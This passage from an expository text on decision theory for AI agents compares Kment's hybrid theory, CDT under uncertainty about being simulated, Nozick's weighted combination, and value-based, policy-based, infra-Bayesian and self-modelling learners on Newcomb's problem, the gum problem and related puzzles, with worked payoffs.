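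Kment argues that CDT goes wrong by letting the agent imagine worlds in which facts beyond its influence are different. In the usual version of CDT, if the past rules out the agent raising its arm, the agent evaluates that act by supposing that a small miracle occurs. Kment instead requires the agent to hold fixed every fact its decision does not causally affect, including the laws, and to evaluate each act on the assumption that those facts permit it.

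This differs from asking how much good an act is likely to cause. Suppose pressing a button before 8 p.m. will improve the world, but Mary will press an equivalent button later that evening anyway. Pressing the button early would cause the improvement, but the agent has no reason to do so because the fact that Mary will press hers already guarantees the good outcome.

Let *w* be the probability that outside facts determine whether the agent does *a*, on the assumption that they permit *a*. Kment derives the formula

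U(a) = w × (EDT's value of a, if determined) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value of a, if not determined).

If outside facts determine the choice, they permit only one act. Assuming that they permit *a* then means assuming that the agent does *a*, and the agent should update on this as in evidential decision theory. If the facts leave the choice open, they permit every act, so the assumption gives the agent no new information and causal decision theory's calculation applies.

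In Newcomb's problem, an agent that is certain outside facts determine its choice takes one box, and one that is certain they do not takes both. Intermediate cases follow from the formula. Suppose the agent gives determination a probability of 50% and thinks itself equally likely to take one box or two. Outside facts permit one-boxing if they leave the choice open, which has probability 0.5, or if they determine that the agent one-boxes, which has probability 0.25. So *w* is 0.25/0.75, or one third, and the same holds for each of the other acts below. The table applies the formula to Newcomb's problem with 99% accuracy and to the gum problem, where lower figures are better:

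| Probability of determination | Only box B | Both boxes | Risk if it chews | Risk if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 | 48.5% | 55% |
| 0.5 | $663,333 | $337,667 | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 | 80.9% | 19.8% |

An agent that thinks outside facts are as likely as not to determine its choice one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, as desired, but it also abstains from gum, unless knowing its own cravings removes the evidence that chewing would give of the gene, as in the tickle defence. With these figures, an agent both one-boxes and chews if it gives determination a probability between about 0.2% and 17.5%, but this range depends on the payoffs. Under this theory, the agent considers whether outside facts fix its choice, whereas the design requires it to consider whether those facts respond to its choice, which is true of a forecast but not of a gene.

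For the same reason, the theory is guaranteed to match CDT only when the agent is certain that outside facts permit every option. An agent that believes in determinism can depart from CDT even on the gum problem, which is action-determined once we count the gene as part of the world.

Kment also has to restrict the principle of dominance, which would otherwise require two-boxing in every version of Newcomb's problem. The arm bet supports restricting it, since dominance recommends raising the arm there. In Kment's version, dominance applies only if the probabilities of the relevant states stay the same when we assume that outside facts permit an act. If those facts determine the choice, assuming that they permit one-boxing raises the probability that box B is full, so dominance does not apply.

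A further objection is that the values of the acts jump when an agent goes from nearly determined to fully determined. Suppose that outside facts give one of the two acts a chance of 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%, while the predictor's accuracy stays at 99%. If the agent thinks box B equally likely to be full or empty, the values stay at $500,000 for one box and $501,000 for both. Once the agent becomes certain that the facts determine its choice, they jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the relevant probabilities jump too. The chance that box B is full, assuming that outside facts permit one-boxing, goes from 50% to 99%. This explains the jump, but the predictor is no more accurate than before, so a designer who cares about winnings has no reason to want it.

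### Wondering whether one is the simulation

An agent that follows unmodified CDT can still take one box if it suspects that it is part of the prediction. Suppose the predictor forecasts each person's choice by running a detailed simulation of them. The simulated person has the same thoughts and sees what look like the same two boxes, so a person deliberating cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) describes the pair as "tethered together" by common interests. If she is the simulation, her choice causally affects the box's contents.

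Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work through the case of an even chance. If the agent is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill box B, which is worth $1,000,000 to the real agent. If it is the real agent, one-boxing costs $1,000. The expected advantage of one-boxing is

0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = $499,500.

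The chance of being simulated could be far smaller. One-boxing is better whenever it exceeds 1 in 1,001.

This calculation assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real one's money. If it values each of those dollars at a fraction *c* of what the real agent does, then at even odds one-boxing is better when *c* exceeds 0.001. An agent that cares only about what happens to itself gains nothing by one-boxing if it is the simulation, so it takes both boxes.

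In the gum problem, the gene doesn't simulate anyone, so the agent makes the usual CDT calculation and chews. It does the same calculation in any other problem where it is sure that no one is simulating it, including those where a predictor uses statistics. *When to take one box, when to take two* argues that taking both boxes is right against predictors who exploit ordinary statistical patterns and are accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. It also argues that CDT recommends one-boxing only against a nearly perfect predictor, who would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. If the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations, the best choice may be to decide at random. Gloria, by contrast, takes one box against any predictor who responds to decision types with more than 50.05% accuracy, whatever method the predictor uses.

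Cooper and colleagues therefore consider a bolder view, on which an agent should identify with anything that reliably acts as it does. The agent might then "be" a forecast even if nobody has run a simulation. It thinks it can influence either the forecast or the physical act, without knowing which, whereas an agent using FDT thinks it influences both.

#### How to divide the probability

An unreliable predictor raises the question of how likely the agent is to be simulated. Take the earlier predictor who simulates the agent with probability *r* and otherwise tosses a fair coin, against whom one-boxing is the better policy when *r* exceeds 0.001. Philosophers disagree about the probabilities in such cases, which have the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about someone who may wake once or twice without knowing which waking it is:

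- "Halfing" keeps the probability that there is a simulation at *r* and divides it equally between the simulated and the real agent. The chance of being simulated is r/2, and the advantage of one-boxing is 500,500r − 1,000.
- "Thirding" divides the probability equally among the expected number of agents, which is 1 + r. The chance of being simulated is r/(1 + r), and the advantage is (1,000,000r − 1,000)/(1 + r).

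CDT switches to one-boxing at exactly the right point with thirding, but only when *r* reaches about 0.002 with halfing. At *r* = 0.0015, one-boxing earns $500 more on average, but a halfer takes both boxes. A designer who wants the best policy from CDT may therefore have to decide what agents should believe about their own location.

#### When this recovers the best policy

Cooper and colleagues use thirding and extensions of it. In their model, a policy sets the probability of each act, and the choices of predictors or twins may depend on this policy in complicated ways. They call a policy compatible with CDT if an agent that expects to follow it sees no gain, by CDT's standards, in choosing differently on a single occasion. Whether the policy that is best in advance passes this test depends on the form of the dependence:

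| How the other choices depend on the agent's policy | Is the best policy compatible with CDT? |
|---|---|
| They come from exact copies | Yes |
| A polynomial with no negative coefficients | Yes, with a finite number of simulations |
| Any differentiable function | Yes, with suitably weighted beliefs about location |
| Continuous but not differentiable | Only as a limit: compatible policies in ever closer approximations approach it |
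| Discontinuous | Not always, whatever reasonable beliefs the agent has about its location |

The result for exact copies comes from Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein in 1997. In the last row, an agent's beliefs are not "reasonable" if it gives zero probability to being an exact copy that exists with positive probability, denies that its choice affects what that copy does, or believes that it could be in a situation that never occurs. All the positive results also assume that random choices made at different moments are independent once the policies are fixed, and Cooper and colleagues show that the results need this assumption.

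Even in the favorable cases, policies other than the best one can be compatible. When the dependence is differentiable, a policy is compatible exactly when the average result, as a function of the policy, does not slope upward from that policy toward any act. The best policy meets this condition, but so does any lower local maximum, and so does a local minimum if the slope there is zero.

Cooper and colleagues give a prisoner's dilemma in which the problem is severe. Dorothea chooses once. Her twin Theodora chooses twice, with a drug that prevents her from remembering the first occasion, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. If Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability

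F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora would behave this way if she simulated Dorothea three times on each occasion, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite otherwise. There are therefore six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, and Dorothea gives a probability of 6/7 to being simulated. Her average payoff in advance is 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p). Three policies are compatible with CDT:

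| Probability of cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available and the middle one is the worst. Once Dorothea expects to follow any one of them, CDT gives her no reason to leave it. The design requires a rule that selects the best decision, so it would need a further principle for choosing among compatible policies. The obvious one is to pick whichever policy looks best in advance, which is how UDT chooses.

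Observations can also undo the result. If the twins in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma wear shoes of different colors, each can see which twin she is and may conclude that she is not the other. To keep cooperating, she would have to allow that she might be the other twin, despite seeing that their shoes differ.

The generalised version has no rule for what counts as depending on the agent's policy. Cooper and colleagues define the best policy as EDT would, by conditioning on the policy. By this definition, one-boxing can be best even if the predictor reads people's genes at birth, although no later commitment could change those genes. A designer who lets the CGTA gene vary with the agent's policy in the same way will build an agent that abstains from gum. To prevent this, the designer must decide which correlations reflect dependence on the choice, and drawing FDT's graph poses the same problem.

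### Adding causal and evidential value

Some proposals try to combine the two older theories more directly. Dorothy Edgington suggested in 2011 that an agent should weight each consequence by the probability that the act will bring it about, given that the agent does the act. Mohajeri (2023), in *Conditional causal decision theory reduces to evidential decision theory*, argues that this rule always gives the same advice as EDT. He uses a case in which a gene causes both smoking and cancer. A long life is worth 10, a short one 0, and the pleasure of smoking adds 1. Cancer shortens the lives of 60% of smokers and 20% of people who quit:

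Smoke: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 11 = 5

Quit: 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

The rule recommends quitting, even though smoking is harmless here. One complete outcome is a short life with the pleasure of smoking. Smoking helps bring about this outcome by supplying the pleasure, so the rule gives the outcome its full evidential weight, including the part that smoking does not cause. Edgington wanted her theory to recommend smoking in this case, but Mohajeri finds no simple way to revise the formula so that it does.

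Robert Nozick proposed a more open compromise in his 1993 book *The Nature of Rationality*. Leaving aside a further term for an act's symbolic meaning, an agent adds an act's evidential and causal expected utilities, each multiplied by a weight. If *w* is the weight on the evidential side and the weights sum to 1, the agent maximises

w × (EDT's value) + (1 − w) × (CDT's value).

The rule matches CDT whenever CDT and EDT agree. In Newcomb's problem with 90% accuracy, EDT favors one-boxing by $799,000 and CDT favors two-boxing by $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box when

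799,000w > 1,000(1 − w), or w > 0.00125.

In the gum problem, EDT favors abstaining by 61.1 percentage points and CDT favors chewing by 6.5, so the agent chews if *w* is below about 0.096. A weight of 0.05 gives the desired answer to both problems.

The success depends on the numbers, as it did with Kment's theory. In Newcomb's Soda, a randomly assigned drink influences which ice cream people choose. The numbers are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with eating chocolate in place of taking one box and eating vanilla in place of taking both. Any fixed weight that makes the agent take one box therefore also makes it eat chocolate, but the design requires it to take one box and eat vanilla. The problems differ in whether the hidden fact responds to the choice, and neither expected utility reflects this difference.

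Changing the stakes shows that no intermediate weight always gives the right choice in both problems. If box A and the vanilla bonus are each worth *x* dollars, EDT favors one-boxing or chocolate by 800,000 − *x*, and CDT favors the alternative by *x*. The agent one-boxes, or eats chocolate, when *x* is less than 800,000*w*, where *w* is the weight on EDT. With a weight of 0.05, the threshold is $40,000. If box A holds $50,000, the agent takes both boxes and averages $150,000, while one-boxers average $900,000. If the vanilla bonus is $30,000, the agent eats chocolate and gives up the bonus without gaining anything. Raising the weight reduces the first kind of error and increases the second. Kment's weights can vary with the agent's beliefs about determinism, but his theory also treats the two problems alike if those beliefs are the same in both.

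The table compares these designs with FDT on the seven requirements drawn from Yudkowsky's proposal. "Hybrid" is Kment's theory, and "simulation" is CDT with thirding and uncertainty about being simulated.

| Requirement | Reflexive model | Hybrid | Simulation | Fixed weights | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with CDT on action-determined problems | Yes, for single decisions | Not if the act may be determined | Yes, if nobody is simulating the agent | No | Yes, for single decisions |
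| Picks the best-rewarded decision when it knows the map | Only if its decision situation causes the forecast | Only if determination is likely enough | Allows the best policy if dependence is smooth, but may allow worse ones | No | Yes, with a correct graph |
| Chews the gum and eats vanilla | Yes | Not if determination is likely enough | Yes, if genes and sodas do not count as simulations | Depends on the stakes | Yes, with a correct graph |
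| Tells the agent how to find what depends on its decision | Yes, by ordinary causal inquiry | Only in part: it asks what the decision causes and whether outside facts fix it | No | No | No |
| Handles partial dependence without jumps | Yes, if the forecast partly reflects the decision situation | No | Yes, if dependence is smooth | Yes | Yes, if dependence comes in degrees |
| Uses one rule with some independent appeal | Yes, but the added arrow is disputed | Yes | Yes, if an agent can identify with a forecast | One rule, with no principle for setting the weight | Yes |
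| Has no reason to bind itself in advance | Not if the forecast uses earlier traits | Not if it thinks its act undetermined | Not if it expects to follow a worse policy | No | Yes, with a correct graph |

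## When the agent must learn how outcomes depend on its decisions

In every design so far, the agent is given the structure of the problem. Gloria receives a map from decision types to outcomes, an FDT agent receives a causal graph, and the proof-searching agent receives the source code of its world. An agent without this information could play the same game many times and learn from the results. What it learns depends on whether it tracks results for single acts or for whole policies.

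### Learning the value of acts

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behavior. The standard theory assumes that rewards depend only on the state of the environment and the action. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues let rewards also depend on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions in each state. Their example is a trial in which a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days these are, so careful driving looks good in the trial. Once everyone knows that such cars are always careful, other drivers start to cut them off.

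Bell and colleagues study "value-based" learners, which estimate the average reward that follows each act and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, box A holds 5 and the predictor puts 10 in box B with a probability equal to the agent's own probability *p* of taking only that box. The average rewards are:

Only box B: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

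All rounds together: p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

| Chance of taking only box B | Average when it takes one | Average when it takes both | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A learner that starts in the top row finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more, so it does this more often. The same happens in every later row, so the learner moves down the table until it earns 5 a round instead of 10. Chance picks the act while the prediction, which depends only on *p*, stays the same, so the learner's experiments work like interventions and give CDT's answer.

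If the predictor could also foresee the result of each random choice, taking one box would always yield 10 and taking both would always yield 5, so the same learner would learn to take one box. Bell and colleagues think their version, in which the predictor knows only the probabilities, is more realistic for AI systems, because these systems can at least act pseudo-randomly and someone with the source code can work out the probabilities.

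### Ratifiable policies

A policy is ratifiable if every act it chooses is best given that the agent follows that policy. Always taking both boxes is ratifiable, because an agent with this policy gets 5 and would get nothing by taking only box B. Always taking one box is not ratifiable, because an agent with this policy gets 10 and would get 15 by taking both.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner's policy settles down, it settles on a ratifiable one, under two conditions:

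1. The learner's chance of choosing an act whose estimated value is at or near the top approaches certainty.
2. If its policy settles, its estimates approach the true averages under that policy.

Common learning rules meet the second condition if the learner keeps a separate estimate for each act in each state, keeps trying every act, and adjusts its estimates at a suitable rate. The environment must also be continuous, meaning that a small change in the policy changes what happens only slightly. Every continuous environment has at least one ratifiable policy, but it need not be the best policy.

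A learner that stops experimenting must meet only a weaker condition, that all the acts it still takes have the same value. Any policy that always chooses the same act meets this condition, so the learner can get stuck on taking one box just as easily as on taking both.

When there are several ratifiable policies, a learner may settle on a poor one. Suppose an agent plays against an opponent that draws its acts from the same policy. Each gets 2 if both choose *a*, 1 if both choose *b*, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing *a*, always choosing *b*, and choosing *a* one third of the time are all ratifiable. In a prisoner's dilemma against such an opponent, only defection is ratifiable.

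The theorem does not cover policies that never settle, but a learner with such a policy can still do well. Suppose it has taken one box for a long time, averaging just under 10 per round, and then tries both boxes and gets 15. It now prefers both boxes, so the predictor starts leaving box B empty. Two rounds at 5 each lower its average for both boxes to (15 + 5 + 5)/3 ≈ 8.3, and it returns to one box. If it weights all past rounds equally and experiments less and less often, it can take one box in nearly every round, even though its policy never stops switching.

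### Death in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, a problem from Gibbard and Harper, Death will come for the agent tomorrow. The agent can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and it will die if it is in the same city as Death. Death has already chosen a city by predicting where the agent will go. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death foresees the agent's probabilities but not the result of a random choice, and survival is worth 10. If the agent stays with probability *d*, the averages are:

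Stay: 10(1 − d)

Flee: 10d

All rounds together: 20d(1 − d)

An agent that stays 90% of the time gets an average reward of 9 when it flees and 1 when it stays. If it switches to fleeing most of the time, Death will usually be in the other city, and staying will look better. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. This is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

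A learner that picks the act with the highest estimated value, except in occasional experiments, never randomizes evenly, so its policy cannot settle. It may visit the two cities equally often over many rounds, but this does not help because Death knows which city it currently favors. If it goes to the other city 10% of the time, its average payoff is only 20 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.8.

"Softmax" learners choose acts with probabilities that rise smoothly with the acts' estimated values, and they favor the highest-valued act more strongly as a "temperature" setting falls. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant of Death in Damascus in which dying in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0, so the best policy is to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time. The learners reliably found this policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-act problem in which the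 only ratifiable policy is to choose each act equally often, and a learner close to this policy tends to move away from it. They proved that the learner's policy in this problem almost surely never converges if the learner keeps exploring, updates all its estimates at the same rate, and becomes ever more sensitive to small differences between them.

### Learning the value of policies

An agent can instead track how well each policy does. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such learners usually converge to the best policy among those they consider. In the Newcomb game above, a learner that follows each policy for many rounds in a row finds that always taking one box averages 10 and always taking both averages 5.

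This method also gives the right answer in Newcomb's Soda, where a randomly assigned drink influences which ice cream people want. If the agent gets a new soda each round and can stick to one flavor of ice cream whatever it craves, a long run of chocolate averages $500,000 per round and a long run of vanilla averages $501,000, as Gloria calculated. The agent can learn these figures without a causal graph because its trials, like the timeless theorist's experiment, change the decision itself.

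The learner needs many rounds to evaluate each policy, and there may be a very large number of policies. It also needs a predictor who responds to the policy it is currently trying. It cannot learn from a situation it meets only once, such as MacAskill's bomb. Bell and colleagues say it remains to be seen how practical it is to learn values for policies.

### Planning for the worst case

A Bayesian learner can need less repetition, because it starts with a list of hypotheses about its environment and shifts its confidence among them as evidence arrives. But the usual guarantees that it will learn to act well hold only if the true environment is on the list. This is a problem for an agent that is part of its environment, because an agent reasoning about itself cannot have a perfect model of itself, as Vanessa Kosoy pointed out in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

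Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor developed infra-Bayesianism to deal with this. A hypothesis no longer has to be a single probability distribution. It can be a set of distributions, which describes some regularities in the world and leaves the rest open. The agent judges each policy by its expected utility under the worst distribution in the set, and chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

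choose the π that maximises min E[U], where the minimum runs over the distributions the hypothesis allows for π.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents the first working agent of this kind. In one test, the more rewarding of two options sometimes carried a small risk of losing 1,000. When 99% of worlds had this trap and a standard Bayesian agent began 99% sure that there was none, the Bayesian agent's median shortfall from the best possible result was about 610, against 10 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the Bayesian agent expected this, its shortfall was 0.4, against 40 for the infra-Bayesian agent. Planning for the worst therefore protects the agent from a bad prior, but leads to a larger shortfall than a good prior would.

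Worst-case planning alone does not lead an agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem. If box B may be full or empty whatever the agent does, the worst case is $0 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both. Kosoy and Diffractor add a device they call Nirvana. The hypothesis contains one environment for each prediction, and an agent that contradicts the prediction in its environment receives an infinite reward.

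| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only box B | $1,000,000 | Infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | Infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent never receives the infinite reward, which serves to make the worst case always one in which the prediction was right. The agent therefore takes one box. It does not have to work out what would follow if its own program returned something else, because each environment has an ordinary payoff for each act.

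Infra-Bayesian agents also keep to their plans after an observation. When an ordinary Bayesian agent learns that something did not happen, it drops that possibility from its calculation. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the possibility's contribution to expected utility as a fixed sum. In counterfactual mugging, where the predictor asks for $10 after heads and pays $100 after tails to agents that would have paid, the agent's calculation after heads is:

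Pay, if she expected payment: 0.5 × (−10) + 50 = $45

Refuse, if she expected refusal: 0.5 × 0 + 0 = $0

The 50 is what tails would have contributed (0.5 × 100). The other two combinations contradict the prediction and lead to Nirvana, so they are never the worst case. The agent pays, as a UDT agent would.

### Which predictors this covers

The device works only if the agent would have some chance of contradicting any wrong prediction. Suppose box B is transparent and the predictor is perfect. The best policy is to take one box if box B is full and both if it is empty. In one environment in the hypothesis, the prediction is that the agent would take both boxes in either case, so box B is empty. The agent takes both, as predicted, and gets $1,000. The prediction is wrong about what the agent would do if box B were full, but the agent never sees a full box and so never contradicts it. The worst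 case for the best policy is therefore $1,000, no better than for always taking both boxes.

Even a small error rate solves the problem. If the predictor mistakenly fills the box 1% of the time, the agent has a 1% chance of contradicting the wrong prediction, which makes the expected reward in that environment infinite. The best policy's worst case then rises to $990,010.

Kosoy and Diffractor's condition, "pseudocausality", requires that a hypothesis allowing a course of events under one policy also allow it under any other policy that would act identically throughout. Perfect predictors cause no trouble in blackmail cases, because a victim wrongly expected to pay gets the letter and can refuse. They do in Parfit's hitchhiker, because a man wrongly expected not to pay is left in the desert and never gets the chance to show he would have paid. One can still represent such cases by giving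 that chance an infinitely small probability instead of zero, but the man would never learn from experience that the driver had misjudged him.

This condition is wider than Yudkowsky's requirement that a problem be decision-determined. His definition requires that the agent be certain to face the decision, and such an agent will contradict any wrong prediction of a definite choice. The wider condition also admits counterfactual mugging, where the predictor asks for money only half the time. It is still narrower than the class of all problems whose outcomes depend only on the agent's policy, since it excludes the perfect versions of the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes. A separate continuity condition requires that choices in the very distant future make little difference now. It allows a predictor that fills box B if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not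 a predictor that fills it if the agent will do so forever.

None of this yet shows an agent learning that it faces a predictor. Aryal and colleagues tested their agent on a Newcomb problem with a payoff of 1 in the transparent box and up to 10 in the opaque one. It took only the opaque box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, which is the best policy for those payoffs. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the accuracy in advance, and they say there is nothing to learn in this setting. With both known, each policy has a single expected payoff, so the agent succeeds by comparing policies, without any worst-case planning.

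### Learners that model themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* instead addresses an agent's difficulty in modeling itself by constructing a class of hypotheses large enough to include worlds that contain the agents using that class. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent's own behavior. If the true universe is in the class, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. In repeated games where everyone sees all the moves, such agents approach a state in which each agent's policy is best given its beliefs, and those beliefs match what happens.

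One example has two identical agents play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, each caring only about the current round. Assume the usual payoffs: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. Neither agent knows that the other is a copy. Each starts with a probability α that it is, and otherwise treats the other's strategy as an independent draw from the strategies it considers possible. Let *m* be the probability that a strategy drawn this way would have defected in every round so far. After a run of mutual defection, the probability that the other agent is a copy is

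s = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

Cooperating is evidence that a copy will cooperate too, and its expected advantage over defecting is 2s − 1. The agents therefore start to cooperate once *s* exceeds one half. If α is 0.2, this happens when *m* falls below 0.25, and if *m* never falls that low, they defect forever. Each round of matching moves makes it less likely that the match is a coincidence, so once the agents begin to cooperate, they continue to do so.

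These agents can thus settle on cooperation, which value-based learners playing against their own policy cannot do. The difference comes entirely from the link, in an agent's prior, between its own behavior and the rest of the world. The paper proves that without this link the agents behave like ordinary Bayesian agents. It argues for a strong link because a universe with two copies of one agent has a shorter description than one with two different agents, so a prior that favors simplicity will favor copies.

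Experience may never correct a prior that links the agents' choices too weakly to those of their copies, because agents that always defect do not find out that their copies would have matched their cooperation. A prior can also link the wrong things. The agents condition on their acts as EDT does, so a prior that links their choice to the CGTA gene would make them avoid the gum, unless the tickle defence applies.
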